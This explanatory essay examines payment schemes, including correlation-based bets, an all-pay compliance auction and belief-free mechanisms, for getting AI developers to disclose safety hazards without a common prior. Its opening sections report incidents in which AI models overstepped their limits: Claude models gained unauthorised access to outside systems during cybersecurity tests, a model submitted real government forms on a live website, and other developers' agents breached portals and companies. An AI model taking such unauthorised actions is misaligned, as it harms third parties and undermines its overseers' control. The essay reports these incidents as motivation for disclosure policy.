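# Paying AI developers to disclose safety risks when there is no common prior

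## What AI developers know and what a payment scheme needs

Companies that develop advanced AI models usually learn about their models' dangers before anyone else, because they run the tests, keep the logs and use new models internally before public release. A regulator that wants to act on a hazard therefore depends heavily on what the developer reports, but by reporting, the developer can lose time, permission to sell its product, or a lead over competitors.

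Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome, here an honest report, and works backwards to rules under which people with private information will bring it about in their own interest. Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for laying its foundations. Many of these rules use payments, and the strongest results on payments assume a common prior, meaning that everyone involved, including the regulator, starts from the same probability distribution over what the developers might know. That is a strong assumption for AI hazards. The question is which payment schemes still work without it, and whether any of them can also guarantee that developers who report honestly never lose money.

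### What developers see first

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts the safety information that developers of the most capable ("frontier") models hold. This information includes the results of safety tests before and after release, evidence of dangerous capabilities such as skill at cyberattacks or biology with weapons uses, records of incidents and near misses, and details of the safeguards, including their failures. A growing share concerns models that developers use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that outsiders mostly cannot answer, such as how long these models run without a human steering them and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

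The volume of records widens the gap between what developers and outsiders know. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the scan had missed, and widened the search to roughly 481 million, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). No outsider could have made that search without the company's cooperation. But the public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators as well as from developers, according to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026).

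In a test, Anthropic asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried 2026) reports twenty submissions, one visa application in May and nineteen in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic discovered the episode in late September, told the State Department and the White House in October 2026, and then published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In that report, Anthropic put the form submissions among four kinds of unintended action and judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

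The White House's task force on advanced AI responded with a statement, reproduced by Curi and colleagues, that called on Anthropic to provide immediate remediation to the affected parties. It also called on Anthropic and every other developer to report incidents at once, cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, and install safeguards against a repeat. The task force called notification mandatory but did not make clear what would happen to a company that kept quiet. Other developers could therefore see fairly well what happened to Anthropic after it disclosed, but much less clearly what would have happened if it hadn't.

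Disclosure can hurt developers in other ways. Anthropic lost time when it chose to temporarily suspend outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after three incidents that it had disclosed in July, as Axios reports in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Charnock and colleagues add the loss of trade secrets, damage to reputation and closer attention from regulators. Rivals may also learn from a warning that the sender has made progress. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements on AI safety and regulation could bring heightened government scrutiny, including investigations and licensing restrictions, as Rahman (2026) reports in *Anthropic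 Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*. That warning concerned the company's policy positions in general, so it is weaker evidence about how much reporting a hazard would hurt a developer.

Developers are also slow to disclose. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a public health-statistics portal, and that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies. Developers may delay partly for reasons other than the losses they expect from disclosure. OpenAI later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation first.

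Regulators can demand information about safety risks, but existing reporting laws are narrow, and a demand is most effective when the regulator has some chance of discovering that a developer kept quiet. A payment gives the developer an incentive to report even when the evidence is in a log that nobody else will read. The payment can be anything that a developer values like money. GovAI recommends trying safe harbours, which shield developers from some legal consequences, to encourage early and candid reports, and *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyses an outright subsidy for reporting.

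### Two developers and a flat payment

A small invented example shows the problem with the obvious scheme, which pays a flat fee, high enough to cover the report's cost, for every hazard report.

Two developers have each finished testing a new model. Each one either holds evidence of a serious hazard (H) or does not (L), and these are the probabilities of the four combinations:

| | Developer 2 is H | Developer 2 is L |
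|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 is H** | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| **Developer 1 is L** | 0.12 | 0.28 |

Each developer holds evidence with probability 0.6. The developers' findings are correlated, as they plausibly would be for companies that train similar models by similar methods, so each developer can use its own result to estimate its rival's. An H developer thinks its rival is also H with probability 0.48/0.60 = 0.8. An L developer thinks its rival is H with probability 0.12/0.40 = 0.3.

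Reporting H costs an H developer 10, which could be in millions of dollars, because restrictions follow. It costs an L developer only 4, the cost of an inspection that clears it. Reporting L costs nothing. The regulator bases payments on the reports alone. Schemes in which payments depend on the inspection result are a different family.

This example assumes that an L developer can claim to have found a hazard. In Ding's model, a laboratory can issue a warning only if it holds verifiable evidence, which rules out false alarms. That requirement fits a working attack on widely used software reasonably well. It fits an ambiguous test result or a near miss less well, because a developer with no solid evidence can still sound worried.

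With no payment, an H developer loses 10 by reporting H, so everyone reports L. If the regulator pays 10 for each report of H, an H developer breaks even. An L developer collects 10, spends 4 on the inspection and keeps 6, so it also reports H, which is a false alarm. Both developers now report H whatever they know, so the regulator pays out 20 every time, and on average 8 of that goes to developers with no evidence. The regulator learns nothing from the reports and still thinks each developer has a 0.6 chance of holding evidence. Economists call the L developer's gain of 6 an information rent, meaning what it earns beyond its costs because the regulator cannot tell which kind of developer it is.

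No other fee makes both types of developer report honestly. If the fee is *f*, an H developer reports honestly only when *f* is at least 10, and an L developer only when *f* is at most 4. At a fee between these, such as 7, H developers stay silent and L developers report H, so the reports are backwards. The regulator can't fix this by reading the reports in reverse, because it would then restrict the silent developers, which changes the incentive to stay silent. Paying for reports of L as well doesn't help, because only the difference between the two payments affects what a developer does, and that difference would have to be both at least 10 and at most 4.

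This problem arises because a developer loses less from a false alarm than from a true one. If inspections were so unpleasant, or false alarms so embarrassing, that an L developer lost 10 or more by reporting H, the flat payment of 10 would work. But much of what a developer loses by reporting a hazard comes from what regulators do when the report is true, so false alarms probably do usually lead to smaller losses. The regulator therefore needs another difference between H and L developers, and the table shows that they hold different beliefs about their rival. A payment can use that difference if it depends on both developers' reports.

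### What it means for a scheme to work

A developer's *type* is the private information that bears on its choices, here H or L. Its *report* is the type it declares, truthfully or not. A *transfer* is a payment to the developer, negative if the developer pays, and it may depend on everyone's reports. The *designer* is whoever sets the payment rule. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes AI regulation in these terms, with the regulator as designer and the companies that provide models as the parties with private types.

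Write $\theta_i$ for the type of developer $i$, $\theta_j$ for its rival's type, and $\theta$ for the pair. Write $r_i$ and $r_j$ for the reports. Developer $i$'s payoff is its transfer minus the cost of its report:

$$u_i(r_i, r_j;\theta) = t_i(r_i, r_j) - c_i(r_i;\theta)$$

A developer that stays out of the scheme gets zero. The probability that developer $i$ of type $\theta_i$ assigns to its rival being type $\theta_j$ is $p_i(\theta_j \mid \theta_i)$. In the example, $p_i(H \mid H) = 0.8$.

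A designer could use staged negotiations, sealed bids or menus of contracts, but the revelation principle makes it unnecessary to search through them all. If a set of rules produces an outcome in equilibrium, a designer can produce the same outcome with a rule that asks each developer for its type and makes honest answers an equilibrium. The designer does this by playing, on each developer's behalf, the strategy that a developer of the reported type would have chosen under the original rules.

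This says that honesty is *an* equilibrium of the simpler rule. There may be others in which everybody lies.

Honesty can be the best policy in a weaker or a stronger sense. A scheme has *Bayesian incentive compatibility* (BIC) if an honest report maximises a developer's expected payoff, given its beliefs, when its rival is honest too. For every type $\theta_i$ and every possible report $r_i$:

$$\sum_{\theta_j} p_i(\theta_j \mid \theta_i)\, u_i(\theta_i, \theta_j;\theta) \;\ge\; \sum_{\theta_j} p_i(\theta_j \mid \theta_i)\, u_i(r_i, \theta_j;\theta)$$

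*Ex post incentive compatibility* drops the averaging. Honesty must be best whatever the rival's type turns out to be, provided the rival reports it honestly, so that a developer that later learned the rival's type would have no regrets. For every $\theta$ and $r_i$:

$$u_i(\theta_i, \theta_j;\theta) \;\ge\; u_i(r_i, \theta_j;\theta)$$

*Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility* also drops the assumption that the rival is honest. For every $\theta$, $r_i$ and $r_j$:

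$$u_i(\theta_i, r_j;\theta) \;\ge\; u_i(r_i, r_j;\theta)$$

In the running example, these last two conditions are equivalent. A developer's costs depend only on its own type and report, so whether a rival's report of H is true does not affect them. The conditions differ when one developer's costs depend on what the other knows, for instance if restrictions become harsher once both companies have found the same hazard.

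The remaining conditions are about whether a developer would want to take part at all. *Interim individual rationality* means that a developer that knows its own type, but not yet its rival's, expects to do at least as well by taking part honestly as by staying out. For every $\theta_i$:

$$\sum_{\theta_j} p_i(\theta_j \mid \theta_i)\, u_i(\theta_i, \theta_j;\theta) \;\ge\; 0$$

*Ex post individual rationality* is the promise that an honest developer never ends up worse off for having taken part, however the rival's report turns out. For every $\theta$:

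$$u_i(\theta_i, \theta_j;\theta) \;\ge\; 0$$

The gap between these two is large in practice. Suppose an H developer is paid 15 for reporting H if its rival also reports H, and nothing if the rival reports L. The developer expects 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2, so it is willing to take part. But one time in five it will report a real hazard, face the restrictions, receive nothing and lose 10. Although a company might accept that gamble, a regulator might have trouble explaining it to a legislature.

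These are the standard conditions of auction theory, where the private information is how much a bidder would pay. *Simple vs Optimal Mechanisms in Auctions with Convex Payments* (2017) sets out the Bayesian and interim conditions in much the same form. The strong versions can be too restrictive. *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* (2025) studies a buyer and a seller whose private information bears on each other's valuation, and finds that the only mechanism satisfying both ex post conditions in that setting is one with no trade and no payments.

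Of the five conditions, only BIC and interim individual rationality involve the developers' beliefs $p_i$. A designer that settles for these two weaker conditions has more freedom in setting payments, but it has to know what the developers believe.

### The common prior and three ways it can fail

Economists usually derive those beliefs from a common prior. In the late 1960s, John Harsanyi worked out how to analyse games between players with private information. He modelled the players' types as drawn at random from a single distribution, with each player learning only its own type. In the running example, the table is that distribution. Both developers start from the table, each learns its own type, and the 0.8 and the 0.3 follow by arithmetic. A designer that knows the table can therefore work out what every type of developer believes without asking the developers.

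Economists call the general view behind this the Harsanyi doctrine. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* describes it as the view that people with no information would all assign the same probabilities, so any difference between their probabilities must come from differences in what they have since learned.

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Two developers with a common prior could not keep openly putting the chance of some accident at 30% and 5%, because each would treat the other's figure as evidence and revise its own. Lasting open disagreement of this kind is therefore a sign that the developers have different priors,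 or that at least one of them isn't updating as the theory requires.

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, first printed in 1995, Morris (2008) asked why economists readily let tastes differ between people but are reluctant to let probabilities differ, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each individual. Part of the reason is surely that a theorist who may give every player any belief at all can explain almost any behaviour. That is a reason for caution in building models, but it gives a regulator no grounds for thinking that actual developers share a prior.

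The regulator also can't easily derive a prior from the historical record. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that nuclear and aerospace engineers can often specify in advance how their systems might fail, but that general-purpose AI systems operate in settings too open-ended for this. It also notes that experts have not agreed on good practice for modelling AI risk.

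The common prior can fail in three ways, which call for different remedies. A second, low-hazard table helps show how they differ. Its probabilities are 0.12 for HH, 0.08 each for HL and LH, and 0.72 for LL. An H developer that starts from this table thinks its rival is H with probability 0.6, compared with 0.8 under the first table. For an L developer, the probability that its rival is H is 0.1, compared with 0.3. Suppose a developer is promised 10 for reporting H if its rival also reports H. If the rival is honest, the promise has an expected value of 8 to an H developer that starts from the first table and 6 to one that starts from the low-hazard table.

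The designer may not know a prior that the developers share. Both companies might start from the first table because they used similar tests and hired from the same pool of researchers, while the regulator can't tell whether they are using that table or the low-hazard one. The regulator is aware that it doesn't know whether its promise is worth 8 or 6, but both developers know. It can try to get the answer from them, or it can look for a *prior-robust scheme*, which is a fixed payment rule whose guarantee holds for every prior, or every belief, in a stated set.

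The developers may disagree among themselves. Suppose developer 1 starts from the first table and developer 2 from the low-hazard one, and the difference doesn't come from private information. The same promise is then worth 8 to one H developer and 6 to the other. The regulator can't discover a shared table by asking, because there isn't one and the developers would sincerely give conflicting answers. Disagreement also makes expected gains an unreliable measure of anyone's welfare. Before the tests, developer 1 would willingly pay developer 2 0.30 for a ticket worth 1 if both turn out to be H, and developer 2 would willingly sell it. Each expects to gain 0.18, although the ticket only moves money from one to the other. Similarly, a scheme can pass the interim participation test because every developer expects a profit, even though they cannot all receive the profits they expect.

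The designer may disagree with the developers. In this case, both companies start from the first table, but the regulator is confident that the low-hazard table is right. A regulator that only lacked information would know to be careful, but this one sets its payments for developers who share its beliefs and sees no reason to check whether they do. The developers act on their own probabilities even if the regulator is right about the hazards, while the regulator uses its own to set its budget. If it promises 10 to both companies and expects honest reports, it sets aside 20 × 0.12 = 2.4 on average, while the developers expect to collect 20 × 0.48 = 9.6.

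## Payments that work when everyone shares a prior

Suppose none of these failures occurs. The regulator and both developers share the prior in the first table, and each knows that the others do. The regulator can get honest reports from both types of developer and pay almost nothing beyond what the reports cost them. This result is the strongest argument for the Bayesian approach to mechanism design, which sets payments according to what each developer believes about the other.

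### A payment of 13 or nothing

The regulator offers 13 for a report of H if the rival also reports H, and nothing otherwise. If the rival is honest, a developer that reports H can expect the following:

| | Expected payment | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H developer** | 0.8 × 13 = 10.4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| **L developer** | 0.3 × 13 = 3.9 | 4 | −0.1 |

A developer that reports L neither receives nor pays anything, so both types do better by reporting truthfully. The scheme satisfies BIC and interim individual rationality, which no flat fee could do here. It works because an H developer thinks an H rival is more likely than an L developer does, and so values the same promise more.

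The regulator pays only when both developers report H, which happens 48% of the time, so it spends 26 × 0.48 = 12.48 on average. The flat fee of 10 per developer cost it 20 and gave it no information. Honest reports of H cost the two developers 12 on average, which leaves them a combined information rent of only 0.48. A payment of 12.5 per developer would reduce the rent to zero.

The payment must be between 12.5 and about 13.3. If it is lower, H developers stay silent, and if it is higher, L developers start to raise false alarms. This range exists only because an H developer is 2.67 times as likely as an L developer to collect the payment, while its report costs only 2.5 times as much. If a false alarm cost 3 instead of 4, no payment would work, because it would have to be at least 12.5 and at most 10. The regulator could still separate the two types, but only by fining a developer that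 reported H when its rival reported L.

Even without a fine, an H developer whose rival reports L receives nothing and loses 10.

### The side bet

In their work on auctions, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that the same idea works far beyond two developers with two types each. *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (1985) gives conditions under which a seller can collect the full surplus, meaning everything the buyers would otherwise gain from the sale. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988) shows exactly when a seller of a single item can earn as much on average as if it knew what every bidder would pay.

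*Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2018) describes the auction in two parts. The seller first runs a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so honest bidding is a dominant strategy. The seller then enters each bidder in a lottery that depends only on the other bids. Bidders can't influence their own lottery, so it doesn't change how they bid, but the seller designs it so that each bidder expects to lose exactly what they expected to gain from the second-price auction.

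In an auction like this, the lottery only has to remove the rent. In the disclosure example, it also has to make developers honest, because no dominant-strategy scheme does. The regulator therefore attaches a bet to the report of H, and a developer accepts the bet by reporting H.

Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon set out the general argument in *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019). Call anything that a payment can depend on a *state*. Here the states are the rival's two possible reports. For a developer of type $k$, let $\pi_k$ be the list of probabilities that it assigns to the states, and let $v_k$ be the rent that it would keep without the bet. The types satisfy *convex independence* if no type's beliefs are a weighted average of the other types' beliefs. In symbols, for no type $k$ are there weights $\mu_m \ge 0$ that add up to 1 and give

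$$\pi_k = \sum_{m \ne k} \mu_m \pi_m$$

Beliefs can be drawn as points on a line when there are two states, or in a triangle when there are three. The weighted averages of the other types' beliefs form a convex region, which is one with no dents or holes. Convex independence means that $\pi_k$ lies outside that region.

The separating hyperplane theorem then guarantees that a flat boundary, which is a straight line in the triangle, separates $\pi_k$ from the region. The designer can slide this boundary until it runs through $\pi_k$, with every other type's belief strictly on one side.

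The equation of this boundary gives the terms of a bet. Its coefficients are a list of charges $z_k$, one for each state, where a negative charge is a payment to the developer. Multiplying each charge by its probability and adding up gives the expected charge, written $\pi_k \cdot z_k$. Because the boundary runs through $\pi_k$ and leaves everyone else on one side,

$$\pi_k \cdot z_k = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \pi_m \cdot z_k > 0 \text{ for every other type } m$$

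So the bet is fair to type $k$, and every other type expects to lose money on it.

Finally, the designer raises the stakes. It charges anyone who claims to be type $k$ the amount $q_k = v_k + \alpha_k z_k$, where the multiplier $\alpha_k$ satisfies

$$\alpha_k > \max_{m \ne k} \frac{v_m - v_k}{\pi_m \cdot z_k}$$

and is at least zero. An honest developer of type $k$ expects to pay exactly its rent $v_k$, however high the stakes are. A developer of type $m$ that poses as type $k$ expects to pay more than its whole rent $v_m$, so it would rather tell the truth.

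In the running example, a flat fee of 10 leaves an H developer with a rent of 0 and an L developer with a rent of 6. A bet that pays 1 if the rival reports H and charges 4 if the rival reports L is fair to an H developer, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. An L developer that takes this bet expects to lose 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5, so the multiplier on the bet must exceed 6/2.5 = 2.4 to outweigh the rent. At a multiplier of 2.5, the fee and the bet together pay 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 if the rival reports H and 10 − 10 = 0 if it reports L. This is the lowest payment in the range found above. Paying 13 instead of 12.5 gives an H developer a small expected profit, so it strictly prefers to report. The general recipe would charge an L developer its rent of 6, but the regulator gets the same result by paying nothing for a report of L.

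### Why almost any prior will do

Convex independence holds for almost all beliefs when there are at least as many states as types. With two types and two states, it requires only that the two beliefs differ, which they do if the developers' findings are correlated at all. If the findings were independent, both types would put the chance that the rival is H at 0.6, and no bet could distinguish them. With three types and three states, the beliefs are three points in a triangle, and the condition fails only if two of them coincide or all three lie on one straight line. Points picked at random have zero probability of doing either. With three types and only two states, the condition always fails, because the beliefs are three points on a line, and one of them must lie between the other two or coincide with one of them.

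A regulator will usually have enough states. If two developers have the same number of types, each one's report provides as many states as the other has types. Adding developers increases the number of states. For example, three rivals with two types each can submit eight different combinations of reports.

The bets can also support much more than a sale to the highest bidder. *Allocating Common-Value Goods* (2025) notes that with correlation this rich, almost any allocation rule can be made workable by some payment rule. A regulator could therefore choose nearly any way of responding to reports and still find payments that keep developers' reports honest.

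But a bet can separate developers only by their beliefs. Suppose that some H developers would lose 15 by reporting and others would lose 10, but all of them put the chance of an H rival at 0.8, so every bet is worth the same to both groups. To get the higher-cost developers to report, the regulator has to offer every H developer an expected payment of 15, which leaves the others with a rent of 5. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argue that the "almost all" result depends on looking only at priors with a fixed, finite number of types, and that cases like this one are typical in a broader family of priors. Other economists later reached the opposite conclusion using a different mathematical definition of "typical". That dispute is hard to settle for AI companies, whose disclosure costs surely vary for reasons that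 have little to do with their beliefs about rivals.

### Evidence that comes in degrees

Real test results often fall between clearly hazardous and clearly safe. McAfee and Reny (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, extended the result to infinitely many types, which could represent every possible strength of evidence. Their model also covers more than auctions. People have already gained some rent from an earlier stage, which could be almost any transaction, and the designer offers them a menu of charges that depend on a later outcome.

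Their condition naturally extends convex independence by requiring that no type's beliefs be an average of other types' beliefs, even over infinitely many of them. They proved that this is necessary and sufficient for *virtual extraction*, meaning that for any positive rent, however small, the designer can offer a finite menu that leaves every type with no more than that rent.

The difference between full extraction, which leaves zero rent, and virtual extraction, which leaves almost zero, matters. Lopomo and colleagues construct a case that satisfies McAfee and Reny's condition but in which, for some types, no bet is fair to that type and a losing one for every other type. Full extraction then fails even with an infinite menu. They also point out that under virtual extraction, people may not choose the contract meant for their type. That is a bigger problem for a safety regulator than for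 a seller, because a seller mostly wants the money, while the regulator is paying to learn what the developer found.

Ambiguous evidence also causes a more basic difficulty. Suppose a third kind of developer has a test result that it thinks is equally likely to reflect a serious hazard or a fault in the test. If its view of its rival is the average of what it would think in each case, it puts the chance that the rival is H at 0.55, halfway between 0.3 and 0.8. More detailed reports from the rival wouldn't help, because this developer's beliefs about them would be averages too. A bet that is fair to this developer and costs an L developer money must then favour an H developer by the same amount, so the regulator can't use it to stop both H and L developers from posing as the one with ambiguous evidence.

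A small change in the numbers would not remove this case. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) studies analysts who report their beliefs about some quantity to a client, who pays them according to independent data. It observes that Crémer and McLean's condition rules out analysts who differ in how uncertain they are. AI developers do differ in how sure they are of their findings, so "almost all priors" is less reassuring than it sounds.

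### An auction for safer models

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024, latest version 2026) proposes a Bayesian scheme for AI companies that relies on competition between them instead of correlation. The scheme, CIRCA, is an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins. A developer's bid is the money it spends on making its model comply with the regulator's standard, which it can't recover if the regulator rejects the model. The regulator measures compliance and clears every model that reaches a minimum level. It then pairs the cleared models at random and rewards the developer of the more compliant model in each pair with a premium, such as a tax credit.

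With only a minimum standard, developers spend just enough to meet it, and those for which release is worth less than that don't submit a model. The premium gives them a reason to spend more. If meeting the standard costs $\underline{b}$ and the premium is worth $w$ to a developer, its best bid is

$$b^* = \underline{b} + wF(w) - \int_0^w F(x)\,dx$$

Here $F(w)$ is the probability that the premium is worth less than $w$ to a randomly chosen rival. In equilibrium, developers that value the premium more spend more, so $F(w)$ is also the chance of winning. The term $wF(w)$ is the expected premium, and the integral is the part the developer keeps as rent.

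Suppose release is worth 0.54 to a developer and the premium is worth 0.36, on a scale where the largest possible total is 1, and meeting the standard costs 0.5. If values follow the uniform distributions that Bornstein and colleagues use, the formula gives a bid of about 0.65, which has about a 91% chance of winning the premium. If the developer doesn't win, it has spent 0.11 more than release is worth to it.

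Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises participation by 15% and spending on compliance by 20% compared with a bare minimum standard. Participation is nearly the same under both when the standard is very cheap or very expensive to meet. They calculated these gains from their bidding formulas, so the figures describe ideal bidders rather than real companies. Part of the gain comes from the additional money, because the bare minimum standard offers no premium. Every developer that joins because of the premium values release at no more than the cost of meeting the standard, so it loses money whenever it loses its comparison.

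The assumptions about values are strong. Each developer has a random total value between 0 and 1, split at random between release and the premium, with at most half going to the premium. All developers' values come from the same distributions, which the developers know. The derivation uses the same $F$ for a rival whatever the developer's own value is, so a developer learns nothing about its rivals from its own value. The general theorem allows many distributions, but the reported gains come from only two for the total value, the uniform distribution and the bell-shaped Beta(2,2). Bornstein and colleagues consider the bell-shaped distribution realistic but don't fit it to data on what release is worth to AI companies.

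The developers keep a rent because their values are independent, so a Crémer-McLean bet has no correlation to exploit. The regulator can run the auction without knowing $F$, since the minimum standard and the pairing don't depend on it. But developers need $F$ to decide what to bid, and predicting the resulting level of safety also requires it.

CIRCA also solves a different problem from disclosure. Developers privately know only how much release and the premium are worth to them, and the regulator can measure how safe the models are. The auction can reward a company for fixing a hazard that the regulator's tests would detect, but it gives the company no reason to disclose a hazard that appears only in its own logs, because that hazard doesn't affect the measured score.

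### Objections, and the result as a benchmark

Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, call full extraction a puzzle because it implies that private information is often worth nothing to the people who hold it, and that designers should typically offer complicated gambles. Neither prediction looks realistic. They list several reasons why full extraction may fail, and most of these already cause trouble in the running example.

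One is risk aversion. The 13-or-nothing payment gives an H developer an 80% chance of gaining 3 and a 20% chance of losing 10. A company that dislikes risk could easily turn down that gamble, since the average gain is only 0.4. The regulator can't raise the payment much, because L developers would start raising false alarms once the H developer's average gain passed 0.67.

The law or a company's bank balance may also cap what a developer can lose, which is known as limited liability. The 13-or-nothing scheme never fines anyone, but weaker correlation makes fines necessary. If an H developer put the chance of an H rival at 0.61 and an L developer put it at 0.59, the regulator could still buy honest reports with no rent, but it would have to pay 127 for a report of H that the rival matched and impose a fine of 173 for one that it didn't. The theorem allows arbitrarily weak correlation only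 because it allows arbitrarily large bets. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) credits the economist Robert with showing that full extraction fails under either limited liability or risk aversion. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) notes that full extraction is also impossible in general if the scheme must satisfy ex post individual rationality.

Collusion is probably the easiest way to defeat the 13-or-nothing scheme. If the two developers agree to report H whatever they find, each collects 13 every time. An H developer then gains 3 and an L developer gains 9, compared with 0.4 and 0 when both report honestly. They don't need a contract, because neither can gain by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. Both developers can also end up staying silent, because one that expects its rival always to report L would earn nothing by reporting H, and so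 reports L too.

The designer also has to know the prior very accurately. An L developer that put the chance of an H rival at 0.31 instead of 0.30 would value the promise at 4.03 and raise a false alarm. *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (2026) calls Crémer-McLean mechanisms "primarily theoretical" because they assume full knowledge of the distribution. Fu and colleagues note that bidders may expect to lose money by taking part if the auctioneer guesses the distribution wrongly. Lopomo and colleagues show that full extraction can survive small enough uncertainty about beliefs, but how small depends on the case.

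Defenders can accept all of these objections and still use the theorem as a benchmark. McAfee and Reny concluded that the rents in most models of private information are an artifact of assuming that people's information is independent. On that reading, a regulator can use the theorem without offering anyone a bet. When developers' findings are correlated, their private knowledge alone doesn't force the regulator to pay them rent, so any rent it pays must have another cause, such as the developers' dislike of risk or its own ignorance of what they believe. For the two developers in the example, the benchmark is 12, the average cost of their honest reports, and anything the regulator spends above 12 under another scheme is the cost of dealing with those other problems.

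## The case for incentives that hold under every belief

The payment of 13 or nothing works only if the regulator has the right table. If both developers start from the low-hazard table instead, an H developer values the promise at only 0.6 × 13 = 7.8, which doesn't cover its cost of 10, so it reports L. The regulator then receives two reports of L whatever the developers have found, so it can't tell a false report of L from a true one.

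A more cautious regulator would look for payments that keep developers honest whatever they believe about each other. It would then not need a table.

### Wilson's demand

The economist Robert Wilson made this caution a general principle, which economists call the Wilson doctrine. Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, trace it to a 1985 article in which he asked for "belief-free" trading rules, which do not rely on the participants' probability assessments. Two years later he argued that game theory works well when it analyses rules that everybody knows, but badly when it treats one person's probabilities about another as equally well known. He wrote that "only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality."

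The distinction fits disclosure payments well. Every developer can read a published payment rule and knows that its rivals can too, but nobody publishes the probability that a rival has found a serious hazard.

Leaks are another reason to want incentives that don't depend on beliefs. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (2022) quotes a warning that someone who can delay an announcement, or spy on the other side, may be tempted to lie after learning what the other side knows. Under the 13-or-nothing scheme, an L developer that hears its rival has reported H can gain 9 by raising a false alarm, while an H developer that hears its rival has reported L will keep quiet. If honesty were best for every combination of types, hearing about a rival's report would give a developer no reason to change its own.

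### From every belief to every outcome

Researchers who agreed with Wilson usually just imposed one of the stricter conditions, ex post or dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust mechanism design*, asked whether those conditions follow from Wilson's doctrine. A *type space* is a full description of what the participants might know and what they might believe about each other, including beliefs about beliefs. Bergemann and Morris asked when a decision rule can be Bayesian incentive compatible on every possible type space.

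*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) states that a rule's incentives hold under every belief if and only if the rule is ex post incentive compatible, provided that what one participant receives does not limit what another can receive. The "if" direction is easy, because a report that is best against each possible rival is also best on average, whatever weights a developer puts on the possibilities. The "only if" direction is more surprising, because it means no scheme can work under every belief without meeting the ex post condition. In the running example, that condition amounts to dominant-strategy incentive compatibility.

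Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, gives a very short proof for a fixed direct scheme, which asks each developer only for its type and uses the same payments under every prior. Suppose that such a scheme satisfies BIC for every prior, including priors that are certain of one combination of types. Take the prior that is certain that developer 1 is L and developer 2 is H. Under this prior, developer 1 assigns probability 1 to an H rival, so the average in the BIC condition has only one term left:

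$$u_1(L, H; LH) \ge u_1(H, H; LH)$$

This is the ex post condition for that combination. Repeating the step for the other three combinations, and for developer 2, gives all the ex post conditions. The same argument turns interim individual rationality into ex post individual rationality, so a regulator that wants developers to take part willingly under every prior must promise that no honest developer ever loses money.

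A scheme that gives a developer a reason to lie when it is certain of what its rivals have found also does so when it is nearly certain, because expected payoffs change smoothly with probabilities. The problem therefore arises even if real developers are never certain. Often a developer has a reason to lie even when it is far from certain, as when an L developer's estimate rose from 0.30 to 0.31 under the 13-or-nothing scheme.

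Considering only common priors doesn't relax the conditions either. The priors in Hartline's proof are common priors, which both developers and the regulator could share. Bergemann and Morris also prove a version of their equivalence for common priors that give every combination of types positive probability, and a supplement extends it to settings with payments. So even if the developers share a prior, a regulator that doesn't know what it is still faces the strict conditions.

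The equivalence can fail when payments must balance, meaning that whatever one participant receives must come from the others. Bergemann and Morris let payments vary with participants' beliefs. With a balanced budget, some decision rules then work on every type space even though no ex post version exists. This exception matters little to a regulator that pays from public funds, but it could matter to an industry fund that must pay out exactly what it collects from developers. Hartline's proof still applies if the fund uses one fixed payment rule based only on reported types.

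### Why the two developers defeat every such scheme

The strict conditions are easy to check in the running example. For each possible report $r_j$ by the rival, let $d(r_j)$ be how much more a developer receives for reporting H than for reporting L:

$$d(r_j) = t_i(H, r_j) - t_i(L, r_j)$$

An H developer reports honestly only if $d(r_j)$ is at least 10, and an L developer only if it is at most 4. Both conditions must hold whether the rival reports H or L. No number satisfies both, so no fixed direct scheme makes both types honest under every belief.

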